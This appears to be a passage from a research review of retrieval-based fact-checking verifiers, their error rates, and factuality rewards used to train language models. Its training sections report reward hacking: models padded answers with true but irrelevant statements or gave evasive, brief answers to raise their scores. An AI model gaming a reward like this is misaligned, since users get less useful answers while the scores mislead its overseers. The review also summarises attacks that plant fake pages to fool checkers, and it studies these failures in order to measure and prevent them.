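Archives often lack the web pages needed to check a claim, even when fact-checkers have already investigated it. Pavlíček and colleagues took 100 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims with evidence from the web, and searched an archive of 72,768 documents. Annotators had cited web pages for 99 of the claims. The archive contained every cited page for only 39 of these claims, and none of the cited pages for 33. One hybrid search returned text from all the cited pages for six claims. The verifier's accuracy was 36% with the search results, compared with 65% when it received the annotators' own notes. Part of that gap comes from replacing concise notes with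 raw web text. Results would presumably be worse for obscure subjects, which have fewer pages written about them.

Outdated pages are harder to notice because they were once correct. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tests models on questions about facts that changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia. Given one current passage and two irrelevant ones, Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024, answered 93% of the questions correctly and 4% wrongly. Adding one outdated passage changed those figures to 81% and 15%, even though the model had the current date and the date of each document. The effect on claim-checking could be smaller or larger, because the task was question answering and the outdated passages were earlier versions of the same articles.

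Preferring recent pages helps only partly. Without date weighting, Ouyang and colleagues found an outdated document in the top five results for 88% of questions and a current one for 87%. Weighting by date cut the share of questions with an outdated document to 50%, but also cut the share with a current one to 70%. Some checks instead need to exclude later pages, to avoid judging an old claim by later events. *OpenFC* (2026) removes pages published after a claim's cut-off date, along with pages whose date it can't determine, which reduces coverage somewhat.

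Sometimes current sources disagree. *Contradiction to Consensus* (2026) compared verdicts based on Google, Wikipedia and PubMed, a database of medical research. The models' confidence was highest when all three sources led to the same verdict and lowest when none agreed. Low confidence could therefore be a sign that sources conflict, but it doesn't show which source is right. Pavlíček and colleagues cite a fact-checking competition in which no system scored above 0.1 on claims with conflicting or insufficient evidence. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) gives the model a description of each source's publisher so that it can weigh credibility. Without such weighting, one unreliable page that contradicts a true statement could fail an entire answer under Binary RAR.

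Agreement between sources can mislead too, if they copied one another. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested language models as judges of claims about invented people. Two locally run models accepted far more false claims when the number of reports rose from one to three, even with a note explaining that all the reports were reprints of one story. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, accepted none of the false claims with that note. However, the experimenters supplied the information about copying, which a real checker would have to discover.

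Warning a model about copies may also weaken the influence of distinct documents. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) cites earlier measurements in which statements about sources had this effect. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) handles copies more directly by having a judge group the cited sources by origin and require at least two origins.

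Machine-written pages make independent evidence scarcer. For each of 1,000 questions, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) collected ten web pages in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, then added up to 20 articles that a language model wrote from those pages. Machine-written articles made up 67% of the final collection but 81% of BM25's top ten results. Answer accuracy barely changed, from 68.2% to 67.7%, because the articles mostly repeated correct information. A checker would retrieve many apparent confirmations that all came from the same few pages. If a policy's own mistakes reached the web, a checker might later retrieve them as support.

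Yu and colleagues also tested articles with deliberately altered names and numbers. With BM25, these made up 24% of the top ten results when they were half the collection, and 19% when they were two-thirds. Ranking with a language model kept them below 0.1% but took more computing. Answer accuracy with BM25 fell by less than three points, partly because the answering model almost never cited the altered articles. This is somewhat reassuring, but the model was answering questions and could choose among sources, which is a different task from checking a false claim against a page written to support it.

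Fake pages written to target a particular claim can also be more effective than these general-purpose fakes. According to *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (2026), a planted page must resemble the claim closely enough for the search to find it and read coherently enough to mislead the verifier. The paper cites a survey of 53 attacks on fact-checking systems, fewer than a quarter of which had a corresponding defence.

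Misleading pages are also cheap to produce. For *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had seven language models write misleading articles. Checking the articles with an AI agent cost 3 to 169 times as much as generating them. Some articles attributed invented claims to real institutions, and the agent could not determine whether these claims were true without experts or unpublished data. If a page like that entered a per-prompt cache, it would stay there for the whole training run.

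## How often verifiers are wrong

A verifier can misread the evidence even when it has the right page. Researchers usually measure this by asking the verifier whether a given document supports a claim and comparing its verdict with a human label. These tests skip claim extraction and search, so a complete checker will usually do worse, as the verifier in the AVeriTeC test did once it had to rely on search results.

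### Verdicts on a supplied document

LLM-AggreFact combines eleven sets of human-labelled claims about news summaries, dialogues, answers written from retrieved documents and similar text. MiniCheck, from the same researchers, is a verifier with 7 billion parameters trained specifically to check such claims. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared MiniCheck with 12 general-purpose language models on 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks. These were the eleven LLM-AggreFact sets, SciFact (scientific claims), Hover (claims that depend on several facts at once) and CoverBench (which includes financial tables and other structured data).

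Seo and colleagues first removed claims that a language model rated ambiguous or unverifiable, which were about 42% of the examples. One was "This is not considered overpopulation", where nothing shows what "this" refers to. They dropped another 3% because the claim merely copied the document, then balanced the rest between supported and unsupported claims. The test therefore has fewer vague claims and fewer trivial ones than a checker would meet in practice.

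The scores below are macro F1 on a version of the test with corrected labels. Macro F1 takes the harmonic mean of precision and recall separately for the supported and the unsupported claims, then averages the two. A verifier that marked every claim as supported would be right half the time on a balanced set, but its macro F1 would be only 33 out of 100.

| Macro F1 | LLM-AggreFact | Hover | CoverBench | All examples |
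|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, with worked examples | 90.9 | 87.9 | 78.5 | 88.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with worked examples | 76.1 | 70.7 | 63.7 | 73.9 |
| MiniCheck, 7B | 86.7 | 76.8 | 60.0 | 81.2 |
| ClearCheck, 8B | 87.1 | 84.3 | 67.9 | 83.8 |

The best overall score went to o1, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, with nine worked examples in its prompt. Adding these examples helped every language model but one. GPT-4o rose from 83.3 to 87.3, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from 67.2 to 73.9. The choice of examples hardly mattered for GPT-4o, which scored between 86.4 and 87.4 with four other sets of nine. Seo and colleagues suspect that the task has too many edge cases for an instruction to cover. Since scores depend on the prompt, a developer can't assume that a model's published error rate will hold with a different one.

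MiniCheck came close to the large models on LLM-AggreFact but fell well behind on Hover and CoverBench, where the verifier has to combine several pieces of evidence. This matters for training because, according to Seo and colleagues, large models are too expensive to score huge numbers of responses. They tried to close the gap with synthetic data. A language model extracted a fact from a Wikipedia page, asked a question about it, answered the question from another page and repeated the process, then wrote a claim that depended on the whole chain. To make unsupported claims, they removed some of the documents or changed a detail. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 25,200 of these examples and 57,000 ordinary ones produced ClearCheck. The same model trained only on the ordinary examples scored about two points lower overall.

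The researchers also classified 68 clear mistakes that the language models made. In 47% the verifier had missed a detail of the claim, and in 37% it had misinterpreted the evidence. Missing details is a problem for a factuality reward because fairly knowledgeable models tend to write answers that are right except for one date or name.

All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence of how well current models do. The problems with the labels, however, would affect any model tested on the same data.

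### Wrong labels and unclear claims

To find bad labels without rereading everything, Seo and colleagues ran four language models on all 1,749 examples. At least one model disagreed with the human label on 40% of them. Three more language models judged the reasoning behind these verdicts, and the researchers kept the 344 examples where all three approved. Two people then read each one, taking about four minutes per example. They concluded that 117 labels were wrong (6.7% of the full set), 159 examples were ambiguous (9.1%), and the language model had made a mistake in the other 68.

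The most common kind of ambiguity was contextual (38%), as when a document has only part of a person's name and the claim has all of it. Another 30% was linguistic, where a word or sentence had more than one reasonable reading. In 20% of cases, the verdict depended on outside knowledge, such as the fact that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United. Numerical ambiguity made up 10%. For example, if a document has 1000.3 and the claim has 1000, the verdict depends on how much rounding is allowed.

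Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous examples raised the scores of nine verifiers by 8 to 13 points, so much of the apparent verifier error came from mislabeled or ambiguous examples. In the ranking, MiniCheck fell from second to fifth, and o1 rose from third to second. On the ambiguous examples alone, MiniCheck scored 30.9, Llama 3.1 8B scored 13.5, and the much stronger o1 scored only 9.4.

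Seo and colleagues suggest that the original benchmarks followed different conventions for borderline cases. Selection probably contributed too, because an example could reach the ambiguous set only if a language model's verdict differed from its label. The corrected set has a related weakness, because nobody inspected a wrong label if it matched all four models' verdicts, and every correction moved a label towards some language model's verdict. People confirmed each change, but the procedure may still favour models that resemble those four over MiniCheck. The researchers also warn against applying their 16% figure for bad examples to the original benchmarks, since they had filtered and resampled the data.

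A test can reasonably leave out ambiguous claims, but a checker used in training has to handle them. o1 passed 87% of the contextually ambiguous claims without worked examples in its prompt, and 60% with them. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 58% without the examples and 40% with them. These verdicts can't be judged right or wrong, but they would still set the reward, so a lenient prompt could encourage the model being trained to write vaguely.

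### False acceptances and false rejections

If 95% of a model's claims are true, a verifier that accepts every claim is 95% accurate, even though its false-acceptance rate is 100% and its J is zero. Macro F1 is low for such a verifier, but like accuracy, it combines false acceptances and false rejections in one number.

Seo and colleagues report F1 scores for MiniCheck and ClearCheck on both supported and unsupported claims, and their corrected set contains 897 supported and 693 unsupported claims. If the scores pool all the examples, these figures are enough to calculate how often each verifier accepts false claims and how often it rejects true ones. By this calculation, ClearCheck scores higher entirely because it rejects fewer true claims, even though it accepts slightly more false ones than MiniCheck.

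| Verifier | What it judged | False acceptance | False rejection | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | Claims with a document | 15% | 22% | 0.64 |
| ClearCheck, with written reasoning | Claims with a document | 17% | 15% | 0.68 |
| Rule-based checker | Mathematics answers | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language-model verifier | Mathematics answers | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | Mathematics answers | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

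The three mathematics rows come from *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of automatic verifiers, most of them in mathematics, code and rubric grading. The rule-based checker never passed a wrong answer, but such checkers can reject "0.5" when the reference answer is "1/2". Rule-based checkers do much worse outside mathematics. On general science questions, they accepted only 35% to 58% of the correct answers.

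The last two verifiers have fairly similar values of J but make opposite errors. The language-model verifier accepts a third of the wrong answers, while AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, accepts almost none but rejects nearly four in ten correct ones. The comparison is rough because the AceMath test used artificially corrupted answers as its wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a verifier leans towards accepting wrong answers or rejecting correct ones depends more on what it checks and who built it than on its type. For a factuality checker, it also depends on the rule for undecided claims. The two kinds of error affect training differently, so a single accuracy figure is a poor basis for choosing a verifier.

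### Agreement with human annotators

Tests that supply a document don't measure how well a checker searches. To measure that, both the checker and the people it is compared with have to find their own evidence. Zhao and colleagues tested BAFE, their two-step checker, on 786 claims from machine-written biographies. They had three annotators with full internet access judge the claims, and took the majority verdict as correct. BAFE agreed with the majority on 89.3% of claims, SAFE on 84.5% and FActScore on 70.0%. These figures cover search and verdict together, but not extraction, because the annotators judged claims that had already been extracted from the text.

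FActScore's low figure is partly due to a change in how its verdicts were graded. In its original test, both the annotators and the checker could consult only the person's Wikipedia page, so a true claim missing from that page counted as unsupported for both. Once annotators could search the whole web, the same verdict counted as an error. FActScore may have judged support from Wikipedia quite well, but Wikipedia support is a worse substitute for truth than the original results might suggest.

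Agreement also differs from accuracy because annotators make mistakes. The three annotators agreed well with one another (a Fleiss kappa of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), but they could still have agreed on wrong verdicts. Suppose that 39 of the 786 majority verdicts, about 5%, were mistaken. BAFE disagreed with the majority on 84 claims and SAFE on 122. If all 39 mistakes were on claims where SAFE disagreed with the majority and BAFE agreed, SAFE would have made 83 errors and BAFE 123. This is unlikely, but it shows that an ordinary rate of label errors could reverse BAFE's five-point lead. FActScore, with 236 disagreements, would stay last wherever the 39 mistakes fell.

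A checker can also be marked wrong when it is right and the annotators are not. If it finds an obscure page that proves a claim false and three annotators miss that page, the comparison counts its correct verdict as an error. Someone has to review the disagreements to decide who was right, and the resulting error rate is only as reliable as that review.

### Graders in OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, released with the model in August 2025, describes a factuality grader built from a language model with web access. The grader looked for major and minor factual errors in answers to prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. People independently judged claims that the grader had extracted, and agreed with it 75% of the time. When OpenAI inspected the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people had, and took this as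 a reason to trust the grader.

In OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, the hallucination rate (the share of claims judged incorrect) was 4.5% for GPT-5 in its thinking mode and 12.7% for o3, the reasoning model before it. GPT-5 made about as many correct claims per answer as o3, 7.2 compared with 7.7, so the improvement didn't come from saying much less.

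A 25% disagreement rate looks large compared with these hallucination rates, and it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's explanation. In the chart, the grader failed at most 12.9% of any model's claims. If the human check used a similar mix of claims, errors that the grader caught and people missed could account for at most about 13 of the 25 percentage points, or roughly half of the disagreements. The other 12 or so points would have to be claims that people judged wrong and the grader passed. OpenAI's explanation could still be right if the sample contained far more flagged claims than ordinary traffic does.

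The comparison between models is sturdier than the rates themselves. If *e* is the true share of false claims and the false-rejection rate is *f*, the share that the grader marks incorrect is

$$f + J e$$

If the grader had a false-rejection rate of 3% and a false-acceptance rate of 25% (both invented figures), J would be 0.72, and the observed 4.5% and 12.7% would correspond to true rates of about 2.1% and 13.5%. GPT-5 would still do better, by a wider margin than the chart shows. This calculation assumes that the grader makes errors at the same rates on both models' claims.

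The GPT-5 card also describes a second grader, used for prompts from LongFact and FActScore. o3 lists the claims relevant to the prompt, then checks them with a browser in batches of ten and marks each true, false or unsure. GPT-5's thinking mode made less than a fifth as many errors as o3. o3 graded its own answers as well as GPT-5's, which would more likely have helped o3 than hurt it. The 75% agreement figure is for the first grader, not this one.

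Results from later system cards are hard to compare with these. Aigazine, a news site, reports that OpenAI again used a grading model with web access for GPT-5.2, and that GPT-5's thinking mode made incorrect claims in about 1.1% of cases in that comparison. If so, GPT-5's rate of incorrect claims fell from 4.5% to about 1.1%, while its share of answers with a major error rose from 4.8% to 7.3%. A change in the prompts or the grader seems a more likely cause than a change in the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns, when discussing safety tests, that graders and datasets change and that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable. Fortune (2026) quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who found that the Astra card doesn't always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

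### Judges that make the same mistakes

One way to compensate for an unreliable verifier is to use several and take a majority vote. If nine judges were each right 70% of the time and made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right about 90% of the time. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested how far language models fall short of this.

Kohli tested models on natural language inference, in which a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. This resembles checking a claim against a supplied document, but Kohli did not test fact-checking itself. Nine models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged 1,000 items, each labeled by 100 people. The models' error rates, measured against the most common human label, ranged from 28% to 36%.

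To see how much the judges' mistakes overlapped, Kohli computed the correlation between the errors of each pair, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they fall on exactly the same items. The average, φ, was 0.391. The number of independent votes that *k* judges are worth is then

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\varphi}$$

which gives 9/4.13, or 2.18. Five judges were already worth 1.96, and at this level of correlation no number of extra judges could bring the total above 2.6. The corresponding figure for the human annotators was 5.8.

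A majority vote of the nine models was right on 72.0% of items, barely better than the best single judge at 71.8%. Judges with the same error rates whose errors were independent would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. Even unanimous verdicts were right only 91% of the time. On two more sets of inference items and a test of choosing the better of two answers, the votes were equivalent to only 2.0 to 2.5 independent ones. The majority did worse than the best judge on both extra inference sets. More elaborate ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority's accuracy and that expected from independent judges, even when they used the correct answers.

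Some of these "errors" are matters of opinion. Kohli drew a third of the items from those that people disagreed on most, so a judge could be marked wrong for agreeing with a sizeable minority. But grouping the items by how much people disagreed explained only 7% of the shortfall, or 13.5% with finer groups. The judges apparently share tendencies that people don't. For example, about half of their shared mistakes were reports of a contradiction where most people saw none. A judge with that tendency would be poorly suited to a reward that penalises contradicted claims.

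The result also weakens any check in which one language model confirms another. Seo and colleagues used four models to look for bad labels, but may have had little more than two independent opinions. Fact-checkers could do somewhat better than Kohli's judges if each ran its own search, since they would differ in the evidence they found as well as in how they read it. If they all read the same misleading page, there is no reason to expect their verdicts to be very independent.

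### Stronger models make errors that are harder to catch

A verifier's error rate also depends on which model wrote the text it is judging. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models answer questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then had each model judge all 15 models' answers without seeing the answer key. The questions had known answers, so the researchers could mark every response right or wrong without relying on annotators' opinions.

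In mathematics, the verifier Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong solutions written by Llama 3.1 8B and 83% of those written by Qwen3-32B, a much stronger model. J can't exceed the share of wrong answers that a verifier rejects, which was 17% for the stronger model, so J was at most 0.17 on that model's solutions, however well the verifier recognised correct ones. Nearly every verifier accepted a larger share of wrong answers when a stronger model wrote them, in the knowledge and reasoning questions as well as in mathematics.

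Overall accuracy can hide this decline completely. Suppose the weaker model is right 50% of the time and the verifier accepts 90% of its correct solutions, while the stronger model is right 90% of the time and the verifier accepts 98% of its correct solutions. If we combine these four invented numbers with the measured rates for wrong solutions, the verifier's accuracy rises from 79% on the weaker model to 90% on the stronger one, even though it misses most of the stronger model's errors.

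Zhou and colleagues attribute the pattern to the kinds of mistakes the models make. Weak models contradict themselves or make obvious errors, while strong models more often make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it, so the result looks sound. When strong models wrote the answers, using GPT-4o as the verifier gave little more benefit than using the far smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

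On hard problems, verifiers often made the opposite error, rejecting correct solutions. They tended to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so they rejected correct solutions when their own were wrong. Gupta and Joshi put the false-rejection rate in this study at 49.0% for the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% for the easiest.

A checker that retrieves evidence doesn't need to know as much already, which should protect it from some of this decline. It would still have to notice a wrong detail in an otherwise accurate, well-written biography, and overlooking details was the most common mistake Seo and colleagues found. The knowledge questions in Zhou and colleagues' test were multiple-choice and came without documents, so it is unclear how much of the decline carries over to claim-checking.

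Comparisons between model generations become less reliable if the grader accepts a larger share of the newer model's false claims. Suppose OpenAI's grader never rejected a true claim, but accepted 25% of o3's false claims and 75% of GPT-5's. The published false-claim rates of 12.7% for o3 and 4.5% for GPT-5 would then correspond to true rates of about 17% and 18%, so GPT-5 would be no improvement. Nothing suggests that the difference in acceptance rates was nearly that large, and the grader's web access makes it less likely. But a single agreement figure pooled over all claims couldn't rule it out.

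The same concern applies to training, which is meant to improve the policy. Zhou and colleagues compared different models, not one model at different stages. Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has directly measured how often a policy under training produces errors that its verifier wrongly accepts. They recommend estimating both of the verifier's error rates on the policy's own answers at the start and end of a run.

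## Training with retrieval-based factuality rewards

Researchers began training models on checkers' verdicts before they had good estimates of these error rates. The early work was mostly offline.

### Ranking sampled answers

In 2023, Tian and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model, on biographies and medical questions. They sampled several answers to each prompt from the model, checked the claims with FActScore and ranked the answers by factual precision. Any two answers with different scores became a pair for DPO. Compared with Llama 2 Chat, Meta's chat version of the model, the trained model's error rate was 58% lower on biographies and 40% lower on medical questions. Since training and testing used the same kind of score, some of that gain may be specific to FActScore.

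*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to general assistants, which also have to follow instructions. Lin and colleagues found that fine-tuning on human-written answers can increase hallucination, because the answers contain facts the model never learned, so training on them teaches it to state things it doesn't know. For prompts that ask for facts, they fine-tuned the model on its own answers instead. They also found that ordinary preference rewards favour long, detailed answers, which leave more room for error, so they added DPO pairs ranked by factuality for the same prompts.

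A DPO pair ranks two whole answers without identifying which sentence was wrong. Reinforcement Learning for Hallucination, or RLFH (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024), turns the verdict on each statement into a reward for the tokens that express it. RLFH also scored new responses during training, while most work in the field stayed offline until 2025.

Offline preference data becomes less representative of the model's outputs as the model changes. Chen, Asai and colleagues add that even the preferred answers contain errors, which the model keeps learning from.

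### A reward for precision, detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which answers from memory. They first fine-tuned it to write a chain of thought before its answer, using 3,000 prompts, each paired with the most precise of ten sampled responses. They then trained it with GRPO on about 4,000 more prompts, with four responses per prompt. Another model wrote the prompts in the style of real users' questions, such as how anti-reflective coatings on lenses work, because selecting fact-seeking questions from a chat log had produced too many poor ones.

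If the checker finds *T* claims in an answer, *F* of them supported, the reward is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{answer beats the reference answer}]$$

The first term is factual precision with 1 added to the denominator. The second rewards detail, with diminishing returns. The third adds μ if the original Llama model judges the answer better than its own. A response in the wrong format gets −1. The checker scores only the final answer, not the chain of thought.

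The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero, but it also lowers the scores of very short answers more than those of longer ones. Under plain precision, the one-claim answer about Yo-Yo Ma scores 1.00 and the longer answer scores 0.67. With the extra 1, the short answer scores 1/2 (0.50) and the longer one 4/7 (0.57), so the longer answer now ranks higher.

The weights determine how much the other terms count relative to precision. With μ at 0.1, beating the reference answer raises the reward as much as ten percentage points of precision. Doubling the number of supported claims raises it as much as about 0.7 points of precision with λ at 0.01, and about seven with λ at 0.1.

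VeriScore's original program was largely sequential and too slow for online training. A faster version extracts claims from all of a response's sentences at once, runs the web searches in parallel and verifies the claims in one batch. It checks a response in five seconds instead of two minutes, so checking the run's roughly 16,000 responses one after another would take 22 hours instead of 22 days. The checker used eight copies of Llama 3.3 70B on 32 GPUs, and training the policy and generating its responses took another 40.

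The main model averaged 68.1% precision across six sets of questions, up from 45.0% for the original Llama. Its answers contained an average of 29.0 supported claims, up from 23.5, and GPT-4o chose them over the original model's in 54.4% of comparisons. The detail term did not contribute to these results because λ was set to zero in this run.

### What each term does

The researchers also trained the model with other combinations of the three terms. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the new answer to the original model's.

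| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

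Rewarding precision alone did not shorten answers in Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' experiment, although they warn that it could, because precision favours short answers. Supported claims rose from 17.5 after the fine-tuning stage to 30.0. The extra 1 in the denominator can't explain much of the rise, because it hardly changes the reward once an answer has twenty claims.

Padding is a likelier explanation, since a model at 70% precision can raise its score by adding any safe general statement. The fall in the win rate to 43.5% fits this, and the researchers suspect that some of the added facts were less relevant to the questions. The model seems to have learned, from the reward itself, a milder form of the padding that Jiang and colleagues taught their models.

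Adding the detail term made the problem worse. Precision and the number of supported claims both rose above their levels under the precision-only reward, but the win rate fell to 36.9%. The researchers found that the model had inflated both figures with true but general statements that had little to do with the question. A developer who tracked only factuality scores would have chosen this model over the main one.

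The answer about Leon Wildes, from an early experiment, shows the same behaviour. The model wrote that details of his work weren't readily available, then turned to immigration law. Suppose such an answer makes 41 claims, all true but only one about Wildes, while a rival answer makes ten claims about him, six of them true. With λ at 0.01, the precision and detail terms add up to 1.01 for the evasive answer and 0.56 for the relevant one. If the judge prefers the relevant answer to the reference, but doesn't prefer the evasive one, the relevant answer's reward rises to 0.66, which is still lower than 1.01.

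A relevance bonus of 0.1 can't make up for much lower precision, so it only changes which of two answers scores higher when their precision is close. That was apparently enough in most cases, since adding the relevance term to the precision term raised the win rate by eleven points and lowered precision by less than two points.

Raising λ to 0.1 brought the problem back. The model wrote 44.2 supported claims per answer, and its win rate dropped to 45.7%. At that weight, nearly tripling the number of supported claims makes up for losing the comparison with the reference answer. The researchers consider either precision with relevance or all three terms with the smaller λ reasonable. They report one result per setting, so the one-point difference in precision between those two could be chance.

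A model trained offline with DPO had a precision of 67.8%, almost the same as the main model's, but a win rate of only 37.8%. This comparison overstates the benefit of online training, because the DPO pairs were chosen by precision alone, with a limit on differences in length, while the main model's reward also included a relevance term. The online run that rewarded only precision had a win rate of 43.5%. By that measure, about a third of the gap in win rate between DPO and the main model came from training online and the rest from the relevance term.

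No human checked any of these results. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cite the cost, about $4 per response, and acknowledge that the model may have adapted to VeriScore's quirks. They tried to limit this adaptation by testing with VeriScore's original extractor and verifier instead of the Llama model used in training, and by replacing the Llama judge with GPT-4o. These changes guard against errors peculiar to one model but do less against padding, because a true but pointless statement should pass with any checker.

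The results on Factory-Hard, the hardest set of questions, which people selected for difficulty, give some reason for doubt. Precision rose from 22.2% to 54.8% and the number of supported claims from 7.8 to 20.2, although the model still had no access to a search engine. Training may have drawn out knowledge that the original model failed to use. But the win rate was 47.1%, the lowest of the six sets, which could also mean that the answers drifted towards easier facts.

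### One contradiction gives zero

Chen, Asai and colleagues designed Binary RAR to remove the incentive to pad answers. An answer with even one contradiction receives a reward of zero. They trained two open reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, on real users' prompts, with eight responses generated for each prompt. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, served as the verifier and checked each response against eight retrieved passages.

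The table gives results for Qwen3-8B, with hallucination rates as shares of claims. WildHallucinations contains questions about a wide range of subjects, many of them obscure. AlpacaEval measures how often a language model judge picks the tested model's answers over a reference model's, with a correction for length.

| Training | Hallucination rate, biographies | Hallucination rate, WildHallucinations | Average | AlpacaEval |
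|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 47.6% | 61.9% | 54.7 |
| DPO on VeriScore pairs | 66.9% | 39.8% | 53.4% | 53.0 |
| Online, general quality judge | 80.4% | 50.3% | 65.4% | 55.0 |
| Online, VeriScore | 51.7% | 29.5% | 40.6% | 42.2 |
| Online, Binary RAR | 45.8% | 29.2% | 37.5% | 53.9 |

The fall from 76.2% to 45.8% is for biographies only, although the paper's introduction presents it as the result for long answers in general. The average fell from 61.9% to 37.5%. On Qwen3-4B, it fell from 66.2% to 37.7%, compared with 46.9% under VeriScore.

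Training with the general quality judge's scores as the reward made hallucination slightly worse. When the researchers corrected the one factual error in a sample response, the judge's score rose by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale, so the judge added almost no reward for factual accuracy.

Training cut the average number of claims per biography from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. Nearly all of the reduction was in incorrect claims, so the model must already have had some way of telling which of its claims were likely to be wrong.

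These figures also make it less of a concern that rules based on contradictions let a model invent details that no document mentions. The hallucination rate fell even though the evaluation counted every claim the retrieved text didn't support as an error, including invented details. Well-known people have plenty of pages written about them, though, so the result is weaker evidence about subjects with almost no coverage.

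### Why a pass-or-fail reward might preserve other skills

In the version for the 2026 ICML conference, Chen, Asai and colleagues add a theoretical argument that Binary RAR makes responses with errors less likely while preserving the distribution of error-free ones. The reason is visible in the best possible solution to the training objective with a KL penalty, which Rafailov and colleagues use in deriving DPO:

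$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here *Z*(*x*) is a number that makes the probabilities add up to one. With a binary reward, every response that passes gets the same multiplier, so if the original model was twice as likely to write one passing response as another, the trained model is too. A continuous reward gives a response that scores 0.8 a larger multiplier than one that scores 0.7, so it amplifies any habit that raises the score even slightly, including padding.

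The guarantee doesn't preserve answer length. Suppose a model writes detailed answers 90% of the time and brief ones 10% of the time, and that 10% of the detailed answers and 90% of the brief ones pass. Brief and detailed answers are then equally common among those that pass, so a perfectly trained model would write brief answers half the time, even though it had kept the distribution of error-free answers exactly.

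In practice, answers can become much shorter than that. With the KL coefficient β at 0.001, the model learned to earn the reward with brief, uninformative answers, and its AlpacaEval score fell. At 0.003, its answers stayed informative. The formula doesn't explain the difference, since 1/β is so large at both settings that nearly all the probability should go to passing responses. More likely, the stronger penalty kept a limited and noisy training run from drifting towards the easiest passing answers.

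Chen, Asai and colleagues don't say which model they used for this test. It was probably Qwen3-4B, because their main run on Qwen3-8B used a coefficient of 0.001 without losing much on AlpacaEval, while their run on Qwen3-4B used 0.003. If so, a coefficient that is safe for one model can be too weak for another in the same family, and a developer would have to find the right value for each model by trial.

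The researchers also tried three rewards between VeriScore and Binary RAR. The first gave 1 to any answer with a VeriScore above 0.5 and 0 to the rest, and the model's general answers got worse because the reward was still sensitive to style. The second was the verifier's rating of the whole answer from 0 to 10, and the model learned to write in styles that the verifier scored highly. The third was the share of claims that the documents didn't contradict, and it again led the model to make true but less relevant statements.

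The Binary RAR paper concludes that the method works because it judges the whole answer and gives only two scores. Its test of whole-answer judging isn't quite fair, because a VeriScore threshold of 0.5 passes an answer with almost half its claims wrong, and a model can still reach it by padding. A threshold of 1.0, which allows no unsupported claims, would have been closer to Binary RAR. The experiments therefore give better evidence against ratings than against checking claim by claim.

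### Comparing the two rewards

In the comparison by Chen, Asai and colleagues, Binary RAR does slightly better than VeriScore on hallucination and much better on AlpacaEval. They say the VeriScore baseline follows Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, but they describe only extracting claims, finding evidence and verifying the claims, and mention no term for detail or relevance. The baseline therefore probably rewarded only precision, which Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had already found to lower the win rate.

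The two runs also differed in length, because the researchers stopped training if any test of general ability fell by more than 10%. The VeriScore run ended after 1,000 steps, while Binary RAR ran for about 2,000. The rule is a sensible way to protect a product, but it gave Binary RAR about twice as long to reduce hallucination. Binary RAR's lead on AlpacaEval, 53.9 to 42.2, is good evidence that it beats an unprotected precision reward, but doesn't show that it beats the three-part reward.

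*Only Say What You Know* (2026) provides a closer comparison, with a VeriScore reward that includes the detail and relevance terms. It proposes a rival method, Calibration-Aware Generation, and reports precision, recall and F1 at *K* on five question sets.

| | Qwen3-8B: precision | Recall | F1 | Llama 3.1 8B: precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.2 | 79.4 | 65.6 | 62.9 | 67.7 | 61.5 |
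| Three-part VeriScore reward | 60.3 | 78.0 | 65.2 | 63.0 | 80.6 | 68.0 |
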